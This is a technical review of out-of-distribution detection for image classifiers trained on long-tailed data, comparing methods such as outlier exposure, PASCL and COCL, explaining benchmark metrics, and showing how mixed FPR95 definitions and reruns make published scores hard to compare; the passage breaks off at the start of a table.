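# Out-of-distribution detection with long-tailed training data, and whether relations between samples help

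## What novelty detection is and how rare classes complicate it

Out-of-distribution detection, or novelty detection, is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier learned in training. An ordinary image classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its training classes, so it assigns one of those classes even to a picture of something else. Detection adds the option of rejecting the picture. Detection is harder when the training data are uneven, with thousands of examples of some classes and a few dozen of others, because a classifier tends to give uncertain outputs for images from rare classes as well as for images from unknown ones.

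Skin lesions show how rare classes complicate novelty detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification*, Mohseni, Yap and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 26,400 magnified skin images covering seven conditions. Of these, 15,609 showed nevi (moles), while only 187 showed dermatofibromas and 184 vascular lesions. The team left an eighth condition, actinic keratosis, out of training and put 439 images of it in the test set. A good system has to identify dermatofibromas after training on fewer than 200 examples, and still reject actinic keratosis. Both are skin lesions photographed in the same way, so the system can't use the style of the picture to tell them apart.

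### From image to score

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the training classes, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or novel, if it belongs to none of them. To see how a detector separates the two, it helps to know what a neural classifier computes. Its layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, and images with similar content should end up with similar features. The last layer then takes weighted sums of the features, one sum for each known class. These sums are the logits. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the K classes into probabilities:

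$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.94. With logits of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, it gets 0.51.

A detector computes one number per input, the OOD score, and rejects the input if the score lies on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the classifier gives any class, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Negating this probability makes a higher score mean a more novel-looking input. Any trained classifier can supply the score without extra training.

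The softmax probability is a poor guide if read literally. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The method still works because real digits usually scored even higher, getting the higher confidence in about 90 of 100 random pairings of a digit with a noise image. A detector only needs the ordering to be right, since its threshold can be set at any confidence level.

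Ordinary training does nothing to produce that ordering, though. Low confidence on novel inputs is a by-product. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, made it an explicit goal. Outlier exposure (OE) adds a large collection of auxiliary outliers to the training data, images from outside the known classes, and trains the classifier to give them equal probability under every known class. The loss, meaning the quantity that training drives down, has two terms:

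$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\left[\text{div}\left(p(x'), u\right)\right]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on ID images, which is small when the model gives the true class y a high probability. The second term measures how far the prediction on an outlier x′ diverges from the uniform distribution u, which gives each class 1/K. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images.

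The divergence takes two forms in the literature. Hendrycks and colleagues use the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \log p_c(x')$, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(u \,\|\, p)$ plus a constant. Later work on long-tailed data mostly uses $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, u)$, with the arguments swapped. Both are smallest when the prediction is uniform, but the original version grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, while the swapped version never exceeds $\log K$. A confidently misclassified outlier therefore incurs a larger loss under the original formula.

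OE works well on balanced data. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using outliers from a large web collection from which they had removed CIFAR images. At a threshold that caught 95% of the novel test images, OE cut the share of known images wrongly flagged from 34.9% to 9.5%. They also noted that when classes are imbalanced, the model could be trained to match its predictions on outliers to the class frequencies instead of a uniform distribution, but the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets.

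### Long-tailed data and its standard remedies

In a long-tailed training set, a few classes have many examples and many classes have few. The usual measure of this skew is the imbalance ratio ρ, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. It is about 85 in the skin-lesion data and can be higher in natural collections. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) lists a ratio of 500 for the 2018 edition of iNaturalist, a wildlife dataset with 8,142 species.

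Most experiments use artificial versions of CIFAR. Cui and colleagues thin out the training classes so that their sizes fall exponentially from first to last, and leave the test set alone. At ρ = 100, the setting most detection papers adopt, the ten classes of CIFAR10-LT shrink from 5,000 images each to these sizes:

| Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
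|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,997 | 1,796 | 1,077 | 645 | 387 | 232 | 139 | 83 | 50 |

The half of the classes with more training images are the head classes, and the other half are the tail classes. In CIFAR10-LT, the five head classes hold about 93% of the training images. CIFAR100-LT, the 100-class counterpart, runs from 500 images per class down to 5, and half of its classes have fewer than 50. The test set stays balanced, so half of the ID test images come from tail classes, and a detector that fails on them scores much worse overall.

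Researchers studied long-tailed training data in classification alone long before anyone combined it with novelty detection. The problem there is that the classifier predicts common classes too often. Two remedies recur throughout the detection literature.

Re-weighting multiplies the loss on each training image by a factor that is larger for rarer classes. The obvious factor is one over the class size, which makes a truck in CIFAR10-LT count 100 times as much as an airplane, but this is often too much. Cui and colleagues argue that each extra image of a class adds less because it overlaps with the existing ones, so they replace the class size n with an "effective number" $(1-\beta^n)/(1-\beta)$. With β = 0, all classes weigh the same, and as β approaches 1, the weights approach one over the class size. With β = 0.99, the rarest class of CIFAR100-LT weighs about 20 times as much as the most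 common, compared with 100 times under plain inverse weighting. On CIFAR100-LT at ρ = 100, weights close to the plain inverse raised the classification error from 61.68% to 66.01%. If a network fits every training image perfectly, the loss is zero whatever the weights, so re-weighting may not change the solution.

*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) corrects a classifier's outputs for class frequency. The probability a classifier gives a class depends on both how well the image fits the class and how common the class was in training. To remove the effect of frequency, the method subtracts $\tau \log \pi_y$ from the logit of each class y, where $\pi_y$ is the share of training images in that class and τ is a tuning constant, often 1. If airplane has 100 times as many training images as truck and τ is 1, the correction between them is log 100,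 or about 4.6, so an image whose airplane logit leads by 4 is now classified as truck. Alternatively, adding $\tau \log \pi_y$ to the logits inside the loss during training makes the network learn a wider margin in favour of rare classes. Menon and colleagues prove that the adjustment is the right one for minimising the average of the per-class error rates, with every class counting equally.

Both remedies change how a model chooses between known classes. Neither has a term for inputs that belong to no known class, and it isn't obvious that they should help detect them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried each remedy on top of OE in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*. Logit adjustment raised classification accuracy on CIFAR100-LT from 39.33% to 42.06% but barely changed the detection of novel images.

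### Two errors, pulling against each other

A detector can wrongly reject an image from a known class or wrongly accept one from a novel class. In the skin clinic, the first error flags a dermatofibroma as novel, and the second labels an actinic keratosis as one of the seven known conditions. Moving the threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. AUROC and FPR95, the usual measures of detection, summarise this trade-off.

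Rare classes make the trade-off worse and are hurt most by it. Mohseni and colleagues plotted the classifier's confidence for each class and found that it was much higher for some classes than for others. With a single threshold for all classes, the known lesions that the detector wrongly rejected came from the under-represented classes. Their own system gives each class its own threshold. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a network that has seen few examples of a class tends to be unsure about new examples of it, and OE trains the network to produce the same low confidence on novel inputs. When they plotted the features of an OE model trained on CIFAR10-LT, horses and ships overlapped heavily with novel images, while airplanes, automobiles and birds were clearly separated from them.

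Models can also mistake novel inputs for common classes. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, attribute the loss of performance to models confusing novel inputs with both head and tail classes. A model can confidently assign an unfamiliar image to a dominant class, so the second error can occur without any rare class being involved.

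A similar task treats rare classes as the outliers to detect. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) split a long tail of skin conditions at 100 cases. The 26 conditions above that threshold were the known classes, and the 199 below it, some with a single case, were the outliers. They did this because nobody can train a dependable classifier for a condition from one or two photographs. A detector that treats rarity as a sign of novelty suits that task but fails at long-tailed OOD detection, where rare classes are among those it must accept as known, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

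### Four ways to use relations between samples

The methods described so far handle each image separately, giving it its own loss term and scoring it from its own logits. This seems wasteful when a class has only 50 examples. Comparing samples might show that a truck classified with low confidence still resembles other trucks more than it resembles any novel image. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue for making such comparisons with a graph of the whole training set, which they contrast with methods that look only at pairs or triplets of samples. But pairs and stored examples also carry inter-sample information. Detectors use this information in four ways, and some methods combine several.

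Relations between samples can enter through the training loss. Supervised contrastive learning pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of different-class images apart. Wang and colleagues apply the pull only within tail classes, and the push only among tail classes and auxiliary outliers, because the head classes are already well separated. Images are compared only during training, so the finished network scores each test image by itself, with no extra computation.

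A detector can also keep a record of the training images and measure how far a new input lies from it. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) describes the nearest-neighbour version, which takes the distance in feature space from the test image to its k-th closest stored neighbour and assumes that novel images are more isolated. A more compact version stores one average feature vector per class, and *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (Peng, Chen and Gu, 2026) uses the distance to the closest of these averages. Rare classes cause problems for both versions. If only 50 truck images are stored, the 51st closest neighbour of a new truck image must come from another class, and an average over a handful of images is unreliable.

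Another approach, mixing, changes an image's features according to its neighbours. Udayangani and colleagues link each training image, including auxiliary outliers, to the k images with the most similar features. A graph convolutional network (GCN) then replaces each image's features with a learned combination of its own and those of the images linked to it. This is meant to improve the features of a poorly represented truck by using those of other trucks. It only works if the truck's neighbours are also trucks, and they may not be, because the data contains so few.

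Finally, a detector can draw on other inputs that arrive at test time. The graph method also does this, building a new graph from test images, known and novel together, so an image's score depends partly on the other images in the graph. AdaNeg, a detector covered in the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead uses actual novel images held in a memory bank. Such inputs provide evidence that no training set can, because they come from the same stream the detector has to sort. But the detector then needs these inputs in order to work, and a clinic that photographs one lesion has no batch of other lesions to compare it with.

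## Test sets, measures and why published scores often cannot be compared

Most experiments on long-tailed novelty detection use one of three set-ups and report the same few measures, but their results often can't be compared. One measure has two definitions in the literature, and the same method's score can differ by several points depending on who trains it.

### Known images, novel images and outliers

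Two of the set-ups train on CIFAR10-LT or CIFAR100-LT. The known test images come from the original CIFAR test sets, which have 10,000 images each. The novel images come from six collections: Textures (close-ups of surfaces), SVHN (house numbers), LSUN and Places365 (both scenes), Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of 200 kinds of object), and whichever of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 didn't supply the known classes.

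Papers usually quote the plain average over the six test sets, which hides large differences between them. Wang and colleagues trained a network with OE on CIFAR10-LT and paired known test images with novel ones at random. The novel image got the higher novelty score in 95% of pairs when it was a house number from SVHN, but in only 83% when it came from CIFAR-100. They tested the components of their own method only on SVHN, explaining that the method's gain over OE was relatively large there. The full method cut the false-alarm rate by 4.0 points on SVHN and by 1.3 on average, so component tests on SVHN probably overstate what each component adds elsewhere.

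These collections were not built for novelty detection, and some of their images show known classes. Tiny ImageNet contains cats and dogs, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that accepts such a cat as known is right, but older benchmarks counted this as an error. Yang and colleagues corrected the problem in their 2021 benchmark, SC-OOD (semantically coherent OOD detection). According to Wang and colleagues, it labels each image as known or novel by what the image shows, regardless of which collection it came from. The long-tailed CIFAR experiments generally use the SC-OOD versions of the six sets.

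The third set-up is larger. It uses ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed selection from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which is a standard collection of web photographs. The known test images come from the ImageNet validation set. For the novel test images, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 other classes at random from the much bigger ImageNet-22k and took 50 images from each. The resulting set, ImageNet-1k-OOD, has 50,000 images, as many as the known test set.

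Nearly all the methods also train on auxiliary outliers. For the CIFAR set-ups, these come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew in 2020 because it contained offensive images and derogatory labels. According to *EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023), researchers have continued to use the 300,000 of its images that Hendrycks and colleagues selected for OE. Feng and colleagues list their outliers as 300K Random Images. The number of outliers used in training also varies. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained on only 30,000 of the 300,000.

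For ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues built a set of training outliers, ImageNet-Extra, from 517,711 images in 500 other classes of ImageNet-22k. These classes do not overlap with the known classes or the novel test classes. But the novel test images also come from ImageNet-22k, so a detector trains on outliers very similar in style to those in the test, an advantage that a deployed system may not have.

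As in the CIFAR set-ups, the ID test set for ImageNet-LT is balanced although the training set isn't.

### What the measures count

AUROC is the probability that a random novel input gets a more novel-looking score than a random ID input, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{out}} > s_{\text{in}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{out}} = s_{\text{in}})$$

Here s is the OOD score, and higher means more novel. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The full name is area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of novel inputs the detector rejects against the share of ID inputs it wrongly rejects, for every possible threshold, and the area under it gives the same value.

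AUROC stays the same if the test set contains twice as many novel images of the same kind, but it changes with the mix of known classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured OE's AUROC on CIFAR10-LT separately for the two halves of the classes. It was 95.97% for head classes and 82.60% for tail classes, which average to about 89%. If known images appeared in the same proportions as in training, the weighted average would be about 95%. A balanced test set therefore gives more weight to failures on rare classes, and the same system would have a higher AUROC in use if most of the known images came from common classes.

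AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends on which group counts as positive. If novel inputs are positive, recall is the share of novel inputs that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of rejected inputs that are novel. AUPR averages the precision over all levels of recall. If ID inputs are positive, recall and precision refer to accepted inputs instead, which gives a different AUPR. Miao and colleagues report both versions, calling them AP-out and AP-in.

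AUPR also depends on the share of positives in the test set, because random guessing yields an AUPR equal to that share. In Wang and colleagues' results for OE on CIFAR10-LT, with novel inputs as positive, Places365 has a lower AUROC than Textures (90.07% against 92.59%) but a much higher AUPR (95.15% against 83.32%). Its AUPR is higher because it has more images, over 30,000 compared with fewer than 6,000 for Textures.

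Accuracy measures the other part of the task, naming the class of a known image. Overall accuracy is the share of all ID test images that the classifier gets right, whether or not the detector flags them as OOD. Head accuracy and tail accuracy are the same share within each half of the classes. Udayangani and colleagues list a head accuracy of 84.92% and a tail accuracy of 62.80% for OE on CIFAR10-LT, which average to the overall 73.86%.

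Not every paper seems to define the tail as the rarer half of the classes. On ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues report a tail accuracy of 20.90% for OE, while Miao and colleagues report 7.65%, even though Miao and colleagues report a higher overall accuracy (44.00% against 37.60%). If both tails held half the classes, head accuracy would have to be about 80% in the second paper, compared with 54% in the first. Miao and colleagues' tail is probably a smaller group of rarer classes.

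Some papers add ACC95, the accuracy on the known images that remain once the detector has caught 95% of the novel ones. A poor detector can score well on it. On ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues' baseline using the maximum softmax probability wrongly rejects 90.15% of known images at that threshold. The classifier correctly classifies 92.61% of the few easy images left, but only 39.65% of all known images. Wei and colleagues found that their method sometimes scored lower than others on ACC95 because it kept more of the known images, including harder ones.

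### One name for two error rates

FPR95 fixes the threshold so that the detector handles 95% of one group correctly, and then gives the error rate on the other group. Papers disagree about which group to fix:

- **OOD as positive:** the detector rejects 95% of novel inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs it wrongly rejects.
- **ID as positive:** the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of novel inputs it wrongly accepts.

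A hypothetical detector shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose it separates 80% of ID inputs perfectly from novel inputs, but gives the other 20% scores with the same distribution as those of novel inputs. In long-tailed data, that 20% would come mostly from rare classes. Given a random pair of one ID input and one novel input, the detector orders them correctly every time if the ID input is from the 80%, and half the time if it is from the 20%. Its AUROC is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%.

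If OOD is the positive class, a threshold that rejects 95% of novel inputs also rejects 95% of the confusable ID inputs, because the two groups have the same score distribution. These make up 20% of ID inputs, so FPR95 is 0.95 × 20%, or 19%. If ID is the positive class, the detector has to accept 95 of every 100 ID inputs, which means the 80 easy ones and 15 of the 20 confusable ones. A threshold that accepts 75% of the confusable inputs also accepts 75% of novel inputs, so FPR95 is 75%.

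The same reasoning works for any share h of confusable ID inputs. AUROC is 1 − h/2. FPR95 is 0.95h when OOD is the positive class. When ID is the positive class, FPR95 is 1 − 0.05/h, provided h is at least 5%.

| Confusable ID inputs | AUROC | FPR95, OOD positive | FPR95, ID positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 4.75% | 0% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 19% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 47.5% | 90% |

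Counting ID as positive is more demanding for rare classes. Since tail classes make up half of the ID test images, a detector that accepts 95% of ID images must accept at least 90% of the tail images, even if it accepts every head image. Counting OOD as positive sets no such minimum. An FPR95 of 35% could, in the extreme case, mean that the detector rejects 70% of tail images and no head images. Both versions are legitimate and suit different needs. Wang and colleagues count OOD as positive because they care about false alarms at a threshold that catches most novel inputs. A clinic worried about missing an unknown condition would also want to know this false alarm rate.

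Miao and colleagues count ID as positive, and their experiments section points out that this differs from Wang and colleagues. The two papers' figures for OE, in per cent, show the effect:

| Training set | Paper | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | Wang and colleagues | 89.92 | 34.80 |
| CIFAR10-LT | Miao and colleagues | 89.76 | 53.19 |
| CIFAR100-LT | Wang and colleagues | 72.62 | 68.69 |
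| CIFAR100-LT | Miao and colleagues | 73.52 | 86.30 |

The AUROC differs by less than one point in each case, while FPR95 differs by about 18.

### Tables that mix the definitions

Authors often copy earlier results instead of retraining every method, and some have put FPR95 figures that count ID as positive in the same column as figures that count OOD as positive. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) defines FPR95 with ID as positive, but some of its CIFAR figures match those of Wang and colleagues, who count OOD as positive, while others match those of Miao and colleagues.

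The table below shows some of their CIFAR100-LT entries next to those Miao and colleagues report under a single definition. PASCL is Wang and colleagues' contrastive method, COCL is Miao and colleagues' method built around an outlier class, and Balanced Energy is Choi and colleagues' method.

| Method | FPR95 in Liu and colleagues | What that figure is | FPR95 in Miao and colleagues, ID positive |
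|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 68.89 | FPR95, OOD positive | 86.30 |
| PASCL | 67.44 | FPR95, OOD positive | 79.38 |
| Balanced Energy | 73.10 | AUPR, OOD positive | 74.86 |
| COCL | 74.09 | FPR95, ID positive | 74.09 |

In the mixed column COCL looks worse than OE and PASCL. Under one definition it beats OE by 12 points and PASCL by 5.

The Balanced Energy entry appears to be a copying error, since Miao and colleagues list 73.10 as the method's AP-out. Choi and colleagues themselves report an AUPR of 73.10 and an FPR95 of 61.15. Their rows for older methods match those of Wang and colleagues, so the 61.15 should be read with OOD as the positive class.

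The AUPR column in Liu and colleagues has the same problem. On CIFAR100-LT, it lists 67.18 for PASCL, computed with OOD as the positive class, and 79.37 for COCL, computed with ID as the positive class. COCL therefore appears to lead by 12.2 points. By Miao and colleagues' figures, its lead is 6.4 points when both methods are scored with OOD as positive and 4.5 points when both are scored with ID as positive.

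Udayangani and colleagues also define FPR95 with ID as positive. Their AUPR column for the CIFAR sets is consistent, but their FPR95 column mixes OOD-positive figures for OE, PASCL, Balanced Energy and Wei and colleagues' EAT with an ID-positive figure for COCL. This doesn't affect the main gains they claim for their graph method, 12.55 points on CIFAR10-LT and 8.51 on CIFAR100-LT, because the runner-up is a baseline they trained themselves. The graph method's lead over the results they copied is less certain. For example, they list OE's FPR95 on CIFAR10-LT as 34.65, but it would be about 53 under their stated definition.

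Even a correctly labelled AUPR can differ because of the test set. On ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues both report an AUROC of 68.00 for PASCL, but its AUPR with OOD as positive is 70.15 in the first paper and 82.69 in the second. A higher proportion of novel test images would raise this AUPR without changing the AUROC. With 50,000 known and 50,000 novel images, guessing would give an AUPR of 50 whichever class is positive. For the maximum softmax probability, which is barely better than guessing here, Miao and colleagues report 35.60 with known images as positive (AP-in) and 74.18 with novel images as positive (AP-out). Those values are closer to what we would expect from a test set with two novel images for every known one.

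### The same method in different hands

That discrepancy led Liu and colleagues to run COCL again on ImageNet-LT from its released code, and they got an AUROC of 73.87, compared with 71.85 in the original paper. For the same method and dataset, Feng and colleagues list 72.10 and Udayangani and colleagues list 69.93. The scores reported for EnergyOE, a variant of OE that computes its score from all the logits together, vary far more: 64.76 in Wang and colleagues, 65.33 in Udayangani and colleagues, 69.43 in Miao and colleagues and 75.57 in Feng and colleagues.

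Chance differences between training runs are too small to explain such gaps, at least on the CIFAR sets. Wang and colleagues trained OE six times with different random seeds, and its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.27 points on CIFAR10-LT and 0.68 on CIFAR100-LT. Elsewhere in the same paper, they give OE's AUROC on CIFAR10-LT as 89.92 and 89.45. These values and the six-run average of 89.77 all lie within half a point of each other.

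Differences in training procedure matter more. Choi and colleagues compared training from scratch with fine-tuning a network that had already learned the known classes. Fine-tuning raised EnergyOE's AUROC on CIFAR100-LT from 71.10 to 76.40 but lowered OE's from 72.91 to 68.68, so OE beats EnergyOE only when both are trained from scratch. Later papers use the name EnergyOE for both versions. Liu and colleagues list the from-scratch figures, and Udayangani and colleagues list the fine-tuned ones.

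A rerun can also omit part of a method. Feng and colleagues report an AUROC of 91.66 and an accuracy of 74.87% for COCL on CIFAR10-LT, compared with 93.28 and 81.56% in the original paper. When Miao and colleagues removed COCL's last step, which corrects the logits for class frequency, they got 91.74 and 75.20%. These scores are close enough to Feng and colleagues' to suggest that the rerun lacked this step, though other differences in training could also have lowered its scores.

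Copying baseline results from an earlier paper avoids the risk of rerunning a method badly, but it introduces differences in training. Wei and colleagues, who proposed EAT, copied their baseline results from the PASCL paper by Wang and colleagues, who had trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 256. Wei and colleagues trained their own networks for 180 epochs in batches of 128 and averaged the outputs of three classifiers. Some of EAT's lead over PASCL may come from these differences.

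The table compares these disagreements with the improvements that papers report. The upper rows give each method's lead in AUROC over the best rival in its paper's main results. The last two rows give the gap between the highest and lowest AUROC that these papers list for the same method.

| | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCL (Wang and colleagues) | 1.22 | 0.41 | 1.67 |
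| Balanced Energy (Choi and colleagues) | 0.64 | 1.35 | – |
| EAT (Wei and colleagues) | 1.88 | 2.13 | 1.84 |
| COCL (Miao and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| COCL with an added loss (Liu and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.97 |
| RSCL (Feng and colleagues) | 1.40 | 1.43 | 2.72 |
| Graph method (Udayangani and colleagues) | 3.33 | 6.05 | 2.49 |
| *Gap between papers, COCL* | 1.62 | 3.57 | 3.94 |
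| *Gap between papers, EnergyOE* | 3.94 | 7.64 | 10.81 |

Every lead is smaller than the gap for EnergyOE on the same dataset. The only leads that exceed the gap for COCL are the graph method's on the two CIFAR sets and, by a little, EAT's on CIFAR10-LT. A small lead can still be real if one team trained both methods in the same way and with equal care, because anything that shifts all of that team's scores largely cancels out. When the scores come from different papers, a small lead isn't enough to show which method is better. For example, on CIFAR100-LT, Feng and colleagues' RSCL, which refines the contrastive approach, beats their own rerun of COCL by 1.43 points but falls 2.14 points short of the score that Miao and colleagues published for COCL.

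## Experiments comparing balanced with long-tailed training

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, but a single team can train the same network twice and change only the data. For each of six detectors, Wang and colleagues trained one ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on the full CIFAR-10 training set and another on CIFAR10-LT at ρ = 100. They averaged the results over the six SC-OOD test sets.

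Of the six methods, only maximum softmax probability trains without auxiliary outliers. The other five, OE, EnergyOE, OECC, NTOM and SOFL, all use them. OECC is a variant of OE with a different penalty on outliers and an extra term that calibrates confidence. NTOM puts all outliers into one class and selects the most informative ones in each epoch, while SOFL spreads them over several outlier classes.

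| Detector | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, long-tailed | FPR95, balanced | FPR95, long-tailed | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 85.86 | 72.28 | 52.52 | 66.07 | 93.45 | 72.34 |
| OE | 96.68 | 89.92 | 14.59 | 34.80 | 92.81 | 73.30 |
| EnergyOE | 96.59 | 89.31 | 14.80 | 40.88 | 93.07 | 74.68 |
| SOFL | 96.74 | 91.13 | 14.57 | 34.98 | 89.13 | 54.42 |
| OECC | 96.27 | 87.28 | 14.77 | 45.24 | 91.95 | 60.16 |
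| NTOM | 96.92 | 92.89 | 14.95 | 29.03 | 91.44 | 66.41 |

Every detector did worse on every measure after long-tailed training than after balanced training. The softmax score lost the most AUROC, 13.6 points, while the detectors trained on outliers lost between 4 and 9. But the share of pairs in which the detector rated a known image as more novel than a novel one tripled for OE, from 3.3% to 10.1%, and only doubled for the softmax score, from 14% to 28%. At a threshold that catches 95% of novel images, OE wrongly rejected 15% of known images after balanced training and 35% after long-tailed training.

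The AUROCs of the five detectors trained on outliers differ by at most 0.7 points on balanced data but by up to 5.6 points on long-tailed data, where their FPR95 ranges from 29% to 45%. Results on a balanced benchmark are therefore little help in choosing a detector for long-tailed data.

NTOM and SOFL, the two methods with outlier classes, kept the highest AUROC but lost more accuracy than OE. Wang and colleagues chose OE as their main baseline because it had "arguably the best OOD detection performance", although NTOM beats it on every detection measure in their table. NTOM's AUROC is higher than the 90.99 they report for their own method, PASCL, but PASCL is far more accurate (77.08% against NTOM's 66.41%).

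Each entry in the table comes from a single trained network, but the drops under long-tailed training are many times larger than the variation between random seeds. A larger network doesn't prevent them. With ResNet34, OE's AUROC on CIFAR10-LT was 89.86.

### Reruns of the older detectors

Feng and colleagues retrained most of these detectors in 2025, leaving out OECC. They count OOD samples as positive for FPR95, as Wang and colleagues do, so both measures are comparable. The table gives AUROC.

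| Detector | CIFAR10-LT, 2022 | CIFAR10-LT, 2025 | CIFAR100-LT, 2025 | ImageNet-LT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 72.28 | 68.68 | 61.38 | 53.81 |
| EnergyOE | 89.31 | 87.98 | 68.76 | 75.57 |
| OE | 89.92 | 88.61 | 72.85 | 68.36 |
| SOFL | 91.13 | 90.60 | 72.97 | 76.18 |
| NTOM | 92.89 | 90.61 | 70.90 | – |

The order on CIFAR10-LT is the same in both years, but NTOM's lead over SOFL shrinks from 1.76 points to 0.01. The order by FPR95 changes. NTOM had the lowest rate in 2022 (29.03%), but OE has the lowest in the rerun (32.81%), where NTOM's is 36.53%. NTOM also falls behind OE in AUROC on CIFAR100-LT.

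The biggest change is on ImageNet-LT, where Wang and colleagues found OE 1.6 points ahead of EnergyOE and Feng and colleagues found it 7.2 points behind. In the rerun, EnergyOE and SOFL, both designed for balanced data, also beat three methods designed for long-tailed data: PASCL (68.63), EAT (69.55) and COCL (72.10). However, EnergyOE and SOFL have lower accuracy than all three.

Only the softmax score keeps the same rank, which is last on every dataset. Its ImageNet-LT results match the 2022 results to the second decimal on all four measures and are probably copies, so they confirm that rank less than they appear to. The advantage of training on outliers is therefore well supported, but the ranking among detectors trained this way is not.

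Newer detectors designed for balanced data have the same problem with long-tailed training data. Liu and colleagues tested three from 2024 on CIFAR10-LT and got AUROCs of 85.15 for NECO, 87.90 for fDBD and 90.06 for IDLabel. The best of these is about level with OE.

### Less data or less even data

The two training sets differ in size as well as balance. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and CIFAR10-LT has 12,406, about a quarter as many. If both networks trained for the same number of epochs, the long-tailed one also had about a quarter as many updates. Some of the fall could therefore come from having less data overall. CIFAR100-LT has the same problem, with 10,847 images according to *Fair Subset Selection across Overlapping Categories* (2026).

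The obvious control is a balanced training set of the same total size as CIFAR10-LT, with about 1,240 images per class. No published study of long-tailed detection seems to include it. This control would still have 25 times as many trucks as CIFAR10-LT, so it couldn't show whether it matters that trucks are rare compared with airplanes, or only that there are 50 of them. To find out, a study would have to keep the 50 trucks and reduce the number of images in the other classes.

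Results at milder imbalance partly separate the effect of imbalance from that of having fewer training images. At ρ = 50, the usual formula for class sizes yields about 14,000 images, only 13% more than at ρ = 100. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, moving from ρ = 100 to ρ = 50 raised OE's AUROC from 89.77 to 93.13, about halfway back to its balanced score. FPR95 fell from 34.65% to 24.73%, and accuracy rose from 73.84% to 83.34%. The small increase in total images can hardly explain such a large recovery. The supply of rare-class images changed much more, with the smallest class doubling from 50 images to 100.

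Miao and colleagues tested a wider range of imbalance ratios (ρ) with a detector that uses a plain outlier class. Its AUROC was 89.91 at ρ = 100, 92.89 at ρ = 50 and 95.20 at ρ = 10. At ρ = 10, the training set has about 20,400 images, well under half of CIFAR-10, but its rarest class has 500. The AUROC of 95.20 is within two points of what detectors trained on outliers achieve on the full balanced set.

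Results on head classes also suggest that most of the damage from long-tailed training comes from scarcity in the rare classes. Head classes in CIFAR10-LT have on average roughly half the images they would have in CIFAR-10. Yet OE's AUROC on head classes alone, 95.97 in Miao and colleagues' tests, is close to the 96.68 that Wang and colleagues report for all classes after balanced training. The two teams trained their networks differently, so the gap of 0.7 points is only approximate, but halving the data for a head class seems to do little harm. Whether the abundance of other classes makes that scarcity more harmful remains untested.

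### Adding a remedy for imbalance

Adding logit adjustment, which improves the classification of rare classes, barely changed OE's detection, even though the trouble lies with those classes. Wang and colleagues had no more success with two other such methods, re-weighting and τ-normalisation. τ-normalisation shrinks each class's final-layer weights according to their overall size, because common classes tend to end up with larger weights.

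Miao and colleagues then combined the same three remedies with an outlier class, and there they helped. The AUROCs are:

| Remedy | OE, CIFAR10-LT | Outlier class, CIFAR10-LT | OE, CIFAR100-LT | Outlier class, CIFAR100-LT |
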